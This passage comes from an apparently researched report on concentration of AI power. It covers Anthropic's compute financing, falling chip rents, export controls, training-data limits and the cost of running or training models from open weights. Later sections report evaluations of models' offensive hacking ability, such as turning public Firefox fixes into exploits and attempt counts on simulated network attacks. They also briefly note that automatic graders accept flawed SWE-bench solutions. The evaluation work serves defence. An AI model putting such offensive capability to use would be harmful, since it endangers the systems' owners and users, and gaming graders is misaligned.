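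If one did, Anthropic's research might suffer before its customers noticed. Downing estimated that less than a third of the company's compute serves customers. If that is right, Anthropic could lose a quarter of its capacity and still serve every customer by cutting the compute for research and training by more than a third. Its revenue would hold up for a while, but its next model would probably arrive later or be worse.

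Anthropic has started to reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases computing equipment, and outside partners find the land and power and manage the data centres. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Leasing gives Anthropic more control over how it uses the machines, but it still needs the same chip designers and factories, and it now also depends on the companies it leases from.

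### Whether Anthropic can pay

The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In November its share offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares to business partners brought the total raised to $107.3 billion. That more than covers the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027.

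Anthropic's ability to pay its later bills depends on revenue growth, and many of those bills are due even if growth slows. About $381 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue. At that ratio, it would need $213 billion of revenue a year, about three times its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than the previous quarter's. Revenue could triple in less than a year at that pace, or take several years if growth slows.

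In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The share offering supports this for Anthropic. But OpenAI was struggling to raise money even after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in early December by World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Investors can apparently restrain one developer while giving another more money than it needs for the year, so their caution doesn't necessarily spread power more evenly.

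### Suppliers that finance their customers

A developer can also get money from the companies that sell it chips. *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that in November 2025 Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic, Microsoft committed up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. A year later, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale. These companies supply memory, fabrication, chip designs and data centres. Their new shares carry no votes on ordinary matters.

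Other financing depends on Anthropic continuing to buy computing capacity. According to Zinner, Amazon will release up to $15 billion, $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches the computing capacity targets in the two companies' contracts. Google offers up to $20 billion, depending on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in its compute agreements. Broadcom offers up to $42 billion for renting equipment.

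When business is slow, such deals cost a supplier less than they appear to. Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the designer's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make and nobody else wanted them, the designer has in effect paid $3 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. During a shortage, it could have sold the same chips to someone else for $10 billion, so the shares cost it the full $10 billion. Chip companies therefore have more reason to finance their customers as demand weakens. But if the developer fails, the designer loses both a customer and its investment.

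The investments also give suppliers a motive to keep a developer going rather than cut it off, even if they would like their own models to win. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Amazon's cloud contract with Anthropic brings in at least $110 billion over ten years, or about $11 billion a year, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about as much as losing a year of payments.

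Guarantees create a similar motive. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the company defaulted, its lenders could seek repayment from Broadcom, so Broadcom has a strong reason to prevent this. A start-up without such a backer would probably pay more to borrow or get no loan.

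### Returned chips and falling rents

By May 2026, when Epoch AI wrote about the shortage of AI chips, rental prices had risen about 30% that year. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, quotes an unnamed executive as saying that rents on multi-year leases for some of Nvidia's most advanced servers had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. The chief executive of Featherless AI, a start-up that runs models for other companies, had just signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average.

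Short-term rents fell less. The price-tracking firm Ornn recorded an 8.8% drop for Nvidia's B200 chip between 8 and 24 November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives the hourly rent of the newer B300 as $7.19, down 7% from the end of October but 58% above a year earlier. If the executive's figure for long leases is typical, data centre owners expect rents to keep falling and are giving up some income now to secure tenants.

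Some developers had rented more computing capacity than they needed. According to World Journal, one well-known AI start-up was reselling its spare capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. SpaceX had cut its short-term asking price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, by about 30%.

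Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about SpaceX's chip rentals, wrote at the end of November that Anthropic was returning chips. But a few days later, World Journal wrote that the company had recently taken surplus capacity from SpaceX, presumably at a good price. Anthropic may have replaced expensive chips with cheaper ones, but neither report establishes this.

Rents may also have fallen less widely than these accounts suggest. TechCrunch reported on 3 December that three providers of rental indices, including Ornn, described prices as fairly stable. That would mean chips were temporarily held by companies that did not need them, while overall demand remained strong. However, the indices mostly cover smaller cloud companies rather than the hyperscalers, which own most of the chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still considered the world's computing infrastructure severely underbuilt,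 although his company benefits if others overbuild.

Smaller cloud companies are most exposed to falling rents because many have borrowed heavily to buy chips. Suppose one collects $35 million a year in rent on a data centre, spends $10 million running it and pays its lenders $20 million, leaving $5 million. If rents fall by a fifth, it takes in $28 million and loses $2 million. Long leases at the old price delay the loss until they expire or the tenant defaults. Investors have noticed the risk. newmoney's *Sell-off στο AI cloud* reports that a fund specialising in these companies' shares had lost about half its value since the start of the year.

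A crash could leave the strongest companies with a larger share of the chips. Lenders to a failed cloud company would want to sell its data centres quickly, and few buyers other than hyperscalers or a developer with as much cash as Anthropic could spend billions of dollars at short notice. Competing developers might lose their computing supplier in the same crash. Chip companies might respond by focusing their financing on the customers most likely to survive.

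However, cheaper chips also help newcomers. A start-up or university that couldn't get capacity during the shortage could rent it for less and choose between sellers. Established developers with long contracts are less free to switch to cheaper chips. If Anthropic agreed to its contracts at 2026 prices and rents then fell by a third, a new rival could pay much less for the same computing work until those contracts expired. Which effect is larger would depend on whether newcomers could still raise money, which OpenAI's difficulties suggest might be hard even for a famous company.

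### What governments can withhold

The United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other Asian countries. The chips never entered China, so the data centres' owners could buy them legally and let Chinese customers use them over the internet.

In November 2026 the American government moved to close this route. It announced that exports of advanced chips to four South-east Asian countries would need its permission, and that it would soon restrict data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies remote access to chips they may not buy. Data centres that had counted on Chinese customers immediately looked for American ones, according to Ronit Jain, founder of the price-tracking firm Liquid Compute. Jain expected the extra supply to lower prices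 temporarily. His company benefits from such trading because it is building an exchange for computing capacity, but B300 rents did fall in the same weeks.

This is strong evidence that a government can control access to chips without seizing or buying them. Within weeks of the US measure, owners on another continent were trying to replace a whole group of customers. Parekh expects the change to make more chips available to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a measure that restrains Chinese developers can also strengthen the leading American ones.

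The export controls have other gaps. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed faces allegations of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Huawei also makes AI chips in China. Even perfect enforcement would not remove the chips that Chinese companies already have.

Export controls also do not let the US government control what an American developer does with chips in an American data centre, so officials would need other powers to restrain that developer. World Journal reports that Democratic politicians, whose party was about to take control of Congress, had proposed new limits on where companies may build data centres, or a halt to construction. Such rules might release developers from some of their contracts for future capacity. They would slow a leading developer's growth but also make it harder for a rival to catch up.

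## Whether training data runs out, and for whom

Text is easy to copy, but the supply of useful text is limited, and developers need more of it as they add compute. If text runs short, the developers that can replace it will gain an advantage.

### Why more compute calls for more data

A language model's avoidable loss comes partly from having too few parameters (weights) and partly from training on too little text. A developer that enlarges its model without adding text reduces only the first part.

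In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance between model size and amount of training text for a given amount of compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that when a model's size doubles, its training text should double too. To test this, the researchers built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used the same training compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests. Most large models of the time were trained on far too little text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens for every parameter, while Chinchilla had 20.

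The Chinchilla rule can be written as two formulas, which together give a third:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

tokens ≈ 20 × parameters

tokens ≈ √(20/6 × compute)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore requires about 41 trillion tokens and a model with 2 trillion parameters. Using a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the text, because the model also grows tenfold.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, about 20, hardly changes with scale. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the avoidable loss is roughly A/N^0.35 + B/D^0.35, where A and B are constants. Because the exponents are about equal, the best split of compute between parameters and tokens makes the two terms about equal at any compute budget. D/N is then (B/A)^(1/0.35), which is about 20 if B is 2.85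 times A.

Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of customers. They call this overtraining. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The table shows how much text different ratios require, assuming a model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models don't.

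| Training compute, FLOP | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100 | 0.9 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,000 | 0.2 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 | 20 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 | 9.1 trillion | 913 trillion |

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people and predicted that developers would use up the high-quality part by 2024. In a 2024 revision, they moved their central estimate to 2028, with an 80% chance that the date would fall between 2026 and 2032.

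The revised estimate starts with about 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. The central estimate is 510 trillion after allowing for uncertainty in each number. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but a model can learn from the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues treated this repetition as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. Their final estimate is the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

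The projected date moved back four years between the 2022 and 2024 versions, mainly because new research had changed which data counts as usable. The 2022 version relied heavily on books, scientific papers and other selected sources, but later research found that carefully filtered web pages are at least as good, and there are many more of them. The 2024 version also took more account of repeated training on the same data. The forecast deserves some caution because it changed so much in two years.

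Outsiders can't easily check the newer forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, still gives the range of 2026 to 2032. It reports that some leading researchers think the supply of good text has already run out, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed how much text their recent models trained on. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on data quantity and quality are already reducing what developers gain from larger pre-training runs.

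Running out of new text would not stop progress at once, because a developer could keep training larger models on the same text. In the formula above, even an infinitely large model would remove only half of the avoidable loss, since the other half comes from having too little text. Increasing text and compute together would achieve the same reduction with about 50 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues put that figure at about 100 times.

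The same formula shows how a data shortage would affect a leader and a follower. Suppose the follower trains with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 408 trillion tokens, and nobody can find more tokens.

| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | How much lower the leader's avoidable loss is, with unlimited text | With the same text as the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 55% | 40% |
| 10,000 times | 80% | 48% |

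A shortage of training data that affected everyone equally would narrow the gap between rich and poor developers. It would also make the leader's model expensive to run, since the leader would have used all its extra compute to make the model larger. But the leader can also use compute and money to get data from other sources.

### Replacing text with compute and money

Training on the same text more than once is the simplest way to get more from it. Each pass uses as much compute as a pass over new text, but the benefit falls with each repetition. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so a developer can't count on repetition to multiply that figure again.

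Choosing training text carefully helps developers with little compute. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1, whose developers removed duplicates and selected their training text carefully. One version has 32 billion parameters, compared with 3 trillion for xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several tests, including a school mathematics competition. In that competition, however, Olmo scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%, so Olmo got about three times as many answers wrong.

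AI models could generate very large amounts of synthetic training data. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than the Chinchilla rule requires for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But models that train mostly on other models' text can become repetitive and lose touch with how people write. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reservations about relying heavily on synthetic data. O'Brien's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* quotes him as saying that generating a quadrillion tokens and feeding them back in "seems inefficient".

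Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace human text in pre-training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the model is no better than one trained on human text alone. The speedup still helps a company short of compute. There is better evidence that synthetic data works in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects synthetic data, images and video to provide enough training data through the end of the decade.

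The cost of synthetic data is mostly compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates the data with a model as large as the one it is training and keeps every token, generation adds a third to the compute needed for training. If it keeps only one token in ten, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training.

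Reinforcement learning also turns compute into data. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, the developer must run about 1,000 attempts to get one correct solution to train on. A developer with ten times as many chips can therefore train models on harder problems.

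Someone also has to create the tasks and the programs that check them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company, Trajectory Labs, makes such practice environments for frontier developers. He says expertise is the main constraint. To create its security exercises, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the number of good ones available to hire is limited.

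Paying people to write enough ordinary text to train AI models would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers instead buy small amounts of specialised work. Forethought cites a report that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples for its AI.

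According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and some people guess that they also use 20% of their compute to produce data. If Anthropic did so, it would have spent about $2 billion on that compute in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage of free text therefore makes developers more dependent on chips and investors, which favours those that already have both.

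### Licences, lawsuits and private data

A developer can also buy permission to use existing text. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported in 2024 that wealthy companies, such as OpenAI and Google, had negotiated licences with publishers and online platforms. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its articles. If a publisher sells the same licence to anyone who pays, licensing raises the cost of entry but doesn't exclude anybody. An exclusive licence shuts out other developers, although losing one newspaper would hardly matter to a developer with hundreds of similar sources.

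Using text without permission can cost more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure every two weeks, but a start-up with the same legal problem might go bankrupt.

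The ruling also gave newcomers a cheaper option, since they could buy the books. Half a million books at $20 each would cost $10 million. If an average book has 100,000 words, they would contain about 60 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 41 trillion in the example above. Books matter more for their quality than for the amount of text they add. Other courts may rule differently on fair use, so newcomers would still face legal uncertainty.

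Many websites now try to keep out AI companies' crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and copy them. A site can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore, or it can refuse their requests. These restrictions affect new text more than old text. Common Crawl, a free archive of over 250 billion pages, still gives newcomers much of what established developers collected before sites restricted crawling.

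Older text may also be better for training. Stanford HAI cites research by the company Graphite finding that AI produced more than half of newly published online content from January 2025. A developer that needs recent human writing therefore has to filter out more machine-written text or pay a publisher for articles it can trust to be human-written.

Google and Meta have data that web crawlers can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and similar platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens of text, and that messaging apps hold about as much again. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because developers' use of data is growing so quickly. They doubted that anyone would use it on that scale, since much of it is poor quality and training on private messages would seriously breach privacy. They also thought it was too scattered among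 competing companies, but Meta owns four of the five services they named (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp). WhatsApp's encryption does prevent Meta from reading users' messages.

Google owns YouTube and could train on its videos as well as their spoken words. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the video on the web is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web's text but not enough to prevent a shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning Google's or Meta's collection, so neither collection has been essential so far.

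### Does a larger number of users give a lasting advantage?

The loop between users and data is stronger when a developer can learn more from its customers. Conversations show what people want AI to do and where it fails. An AI system that writes software also gets a clear signal when its program works or crashes.

The benefit of more users depends on how rare the information is. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two styles of answer people prefer. With a million ratings, it can estimate the share who prefer each style to within about 0.1 percentage points. With 100 million, it can estimate the share to within 0.01, but the extra precision makes no practical difference. But if an unusual task comes up once in a million conversations, a developer with 100 million conversations sees it about 100 times, while one with a million sees it about once. The largest developer's advantage should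 therefore be greatest for unusual tasks and smallest for common ones.

Some indirect evidence suggests that usage data has not given anyone a lasting lead. ChatGPT had by far the largest audience of any AI chatbot in 2023 and 2024, yet OpenAI lost the long lead that GPT-4 had given it. OpenAI might still have done worse without the data. The evidence also comes from general-purpose models, so it is weaker for specialised products, such as those for lawyers or factories.

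Developers often can't train on the most valuable conversations. Forethought observes that promising never to train on a company's data is currently the best way to sell AI to businesses. A business that pays for confidential analysis therefore gives the developer revenue but perhaps no training data. A smaller developer that persuades ten hospitals to share their records could learn more about medicine than a large one with millions of casual users.

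### The Goodhart Singularity

The case for usage data is stronger if AI can learn most work only by doing it. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues for this view in response to the idea that a company could automate its AI research and then produce superhuman ability in every field without leaving its data centre.

1. AI systems get good at what they practise. This is why a model could do better than Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law.
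2. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Programming is the main exception, because the code that people left online is the work.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap, because AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a simulated task resembled the real one.
5. Developers therefore have to put AI to work throughout the economy to get the data, which is slow and expensive.

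Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An isolated AI that used tests to improve itself would get better at the tests but might not get better at anything else. High scores can mislead even in programming. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering.

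Reed also has a deeper objection to simulation, which he calls more speculative. He argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, even the customers may not know whether they will like a new restaurant until it opens. He takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices reveal knowledge no planner could collect in advance.

If Reed is right, a developer that kept its best AI to itself would fall behind one that sold it widely, at least in work whose results are hard to check. Companies with detailed records of real work would have much more bargaining power. Reed thinks Ukraine already uses its battlefield data as a bargaining tool. He is fairly confident that no AI company has data good enough to show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

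Power can still be concentrated even if AI is widely deployed. Reed suggests that developers might take over one industry after another and run the businesses themselves to own the data. A developer could also build factories and have its workers wear cameras.

Forethought's reply distinguishes a trained model from the method used to train it. A model that has learned only chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master both games. The transformer, first designed for text, also works for images and sound. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people use them to study physics. An automated research team could therefore invent a method that learns as efficiently as a person, test it on many kinds of computer task, and then use it to train models for real jobs with little data. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens,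 four months of recording would provide over 300 years of experience per occupation.

Forethought agrees that data shortages would slow progress. AI may at first be bad at using methods it invents, because it learned today's methods from millions of human explanations and nobody will have written about the new ones. Once it is better than the best experts, it also has to create training examples better than any people can give it. Forethought expects such problems to make a software intelligence explosion take no more than twice as long. It thinks a data shortage could cause a longer delay earlier, before AI can do AI research by itself.

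The AlphaZero example is a weaker answer to Reed than it looks. Chess and Go have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a computer can play millions of games and score each one perfectly. The example shows that a learning method can transfer between fields where practice is unlimited and results are easy to check, but Reed's argument is about all other fields. People are a better example because they learn messy tasks from little data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more practice. This shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that an isolated research team would discover how to do it within a year.

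Reed and Forethought also disagree about how long collecting the missing data would take. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt would fail and the researchers would need time to learn from it. He expects such delays to add up to several years. Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

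Companies could refuse to provide the data, fearing, as Nadella does, that competitors could then buy their expertise. Forethought thinks developers could persuade them by offering enough money or shares, or by training a separate copy of the model for each company's exclusive use. A company that refused might also lose customers to a rival that agreed. In that case, the data's owners would have the most bargaining power before their competitors sold their own data.

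Even on Reed's view, a secretive developer could sell last year's model to everyone, learn from how people use it, and keep this year's model for itself. It would learn less about the newest model's mistakes, but would still get much of the data it needs about real work. Reed's argument also doesn't apply much to skills that an AI can practise and check by itself, such as hacking. A developer could secretly build an AI that is dangerously good at hacking long before that AI could run a hospital.

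## What copied or published weights are worth without hardware

Thieves can steal the weights of a developer's secret best model, and other developers publish weights for anyone to download. Either way, someone gets a working model without paying for the chips, data and experiments behind it. If the weights were worth as much to whoever obtained them as to the company that trained the model, scarce hardware would give nobody much power. According to Gretzinger, running a model is harder than copying its weights but easier than training it.

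The value of copied or published weights depends on the new owner's hardware. For example, renting 1,000 H100 chips for a year would cost about $26 million at an assumed $3 an hour each, which a large university or a medium-sized company could afford.

### Running a published model

In early November 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Mistral (2026) reports that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are used for any one token. The model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, but the chips running it have to hold all the parameters in memory.

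Memory determines the smallest number of chips that can run the model. Developers save memory by rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which slightly reduces accuracy. For an older model with 123 billion parameters, Mistral (2024) listed memory requirements of about 297 gigabytes at 16 bits and 75 at 4 bits. At the same ratio, Large 4 needs about 640 gigabytes at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill eight of them and leave no memory for processing requests. Spheron, which rents out chips, lists eight H100s as the minimum even for Mistral's previous large model, which has 675 billion parameters. With 16 chips per copy, the organisation could run 62 copies of Large 4, each answering many people at once.

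At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 104 billion operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it rarely gets near that speed when writing text, because it spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory. If it reaches 10% of its peak:

tokens per second = 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 / (2 × 52 × 10⁹) ≈ 960,000

That is 83 billion tokens a day, or about 19,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second. The 10% is a guess, and the formula leaves out the extra computation that long texts require. Even at peak speed, the chips could not produce more than 830 billion tokens a day.

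OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of 2025 was about 1,740 times as large as the smaller owner's. If OpenAI ran the same model on all those chips, it could hold more than 33 million conversations at once, but its answers would be no better.

### Training a successor

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, though it calls this figure speculative. Chips run closer to their peak speed in training because they process many tokens together. At 40% of peak, 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years for the same run:

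5 × 10²⁶ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁹ seconds

The final training run would take about eight days on all of OpenAI's chips, though OpenAI could not do this in practice because its chips are spread across many sites and most are in use. The estimate of 40 years for the smaller owner also covers only the final run and leaves out experiments. In 2024, final runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development. If the smaller owner's final run were a similar share of its compute, the whole project would take about 400 years, although the owner would replace its chips with faster ones long before then.

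However, many good models need far less training compute than Grok 4. The table shows the same calculation for four of Epoch AI's estimates. The scores are from Epoch's Capabilities Index and have margins of error of several points.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Score | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on OpenAI's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | 40 years | 8 days |
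| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | 5 years | 26 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | 4 months | 1.7 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 5½ months | 2.3 hours |

The last two are open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Better methods explain part of the difference, and Grok 4 may have been unusually wasteful. Mistral trained its previous large model from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. An organisation with a few thousand chips can therefore train a model nearly as good as the best models of some months earlier if it already knows which methods work, but it can't train the next leading model.

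Published weights can also save a developer much of the work of building a better model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages that follow pre-training. If a round of post-training took 5 × 10²³ FLOP, for example, 1,000 H100s could finish it in about two weeks. Anyone who downloads open weights can post-train them, but so can the original developer, with more chips and more attempts to find what helps.

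The owners of many small computers can't pool them to train a large model over the internet using the ordinary method. Each training step changes the weights, and all the machines have to combine their changes before the next step. At two bytes per parameter, the changes to a model of Large 4's size amount to 2.1 terabytes. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit a second would take almost five hours, so 100,000 steps would take over 50 years. Compressing the changes or exchanging them less often would shorten this, but Gretzinger expects any attempt at a frontier run to fail because of the delay. Running a finished model over such a network is much easier, because separate machines can answer separate questions.

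Anyone who has a model's weights can therefore use its present abilities, but how much they can use them depends on their inference compute. To stay at the frontier, they also need compute for training and research, or someone else who keeps publishing new weights.

### When a small amount of computing is enough

A model that succeeds only one time in a hundred can still be useful for tasks that have to succeed only once, such as finding a scientific result, a plan or a weakness in a piece of software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. At that price, a developer's advantage in chips does little to protect defenders.

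Other uses of AI require large numbers of tokens, though sometimes fewer than one might expect. A government that wanted a model to read everything 50 million people write, at 5,000 tokens each a day, would need to process 250 billion tokens a day. Reading is faster than writing because the chips can process a whole text at once. At 40% of peak speed, the 1,000 H100s could read 330 billion tokens a day with Large 4. Replacing workers would take more chips. A million AI office workers, each writing 50 tokens a second for eight hours a day, would produce 1.4 trillion tokens a day and occupy about 17,000 chips, without counting what they read.

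Models that reason at length raise these numbers. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured models' hacking ability by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks they can handle. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. The 1,000 chips in the example could run 41,000 attempts a day at the smaller budget or 8,300 at the larger one.

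The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, allows much longer attempts. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models had up to 100 million tokens for a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The 1,000 chips could run about 830 such attempts a day. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others.

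Extra attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the same attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, succeeded in six or seven. If attempts are independent, a user of Kimi K3 needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with three or four for the best closed model. Someone with eight or ten times the hardware could therefore get a similar result from the weaker model. This works only if failure has few consequences. The simulated network has no defenders, but a real company might notice the first few attempts and block the rest.

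More attempts also don't help if the model can't do the task at all. In a test of exploiting weaknesses in the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. A bank that relied on Kimi K3 to find its weak points could miss some that a criminal with a better model would find.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the closest thing to a substitute that would keep a closed developer from becoming a gatekeeper. To measure how far they lag, researchers find the first closed model that scored as well as an open-weight one and count the months between them. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. AISI compared models on hacking tasks. Its American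 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combined results from several fields, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Who measured, and what | Open-weight models | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
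| CAISI, combined measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, combined measure | Average since January | May | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | July | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, length of task | Trend across models | September | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | October | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, combined measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | 3 months |
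| Raschka, combined measure | Amazon Ergo | December | 6 months |

The lag of open-weight models has not clearly shrunk. Epoch AI put the average at three months and 7 points on its index in October 2025, and at four months and 8 points the following May. AISI found that open-weight models were catching up at hacking, where their lag fell from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months. But Epoch AI's later figure for hacking, based on different tests, is at the upper end of AISI's newer range.

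A trend on a single index can mislead. In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) projected that the shrinking gap for open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index would reach zero around 3 December. But across 18 separate benchmarks, he found an average lag of just under five months that had hardly changed. On 3 December, by coincidence, Raschka measured the best open-weight model's lag at 93 days on a related index.

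All these figures measure the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has matched, and they don't predict how long today's best model will stay ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results for earlier models did not show whether open-weight models would soon match these two. In late July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still put Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent closed models.

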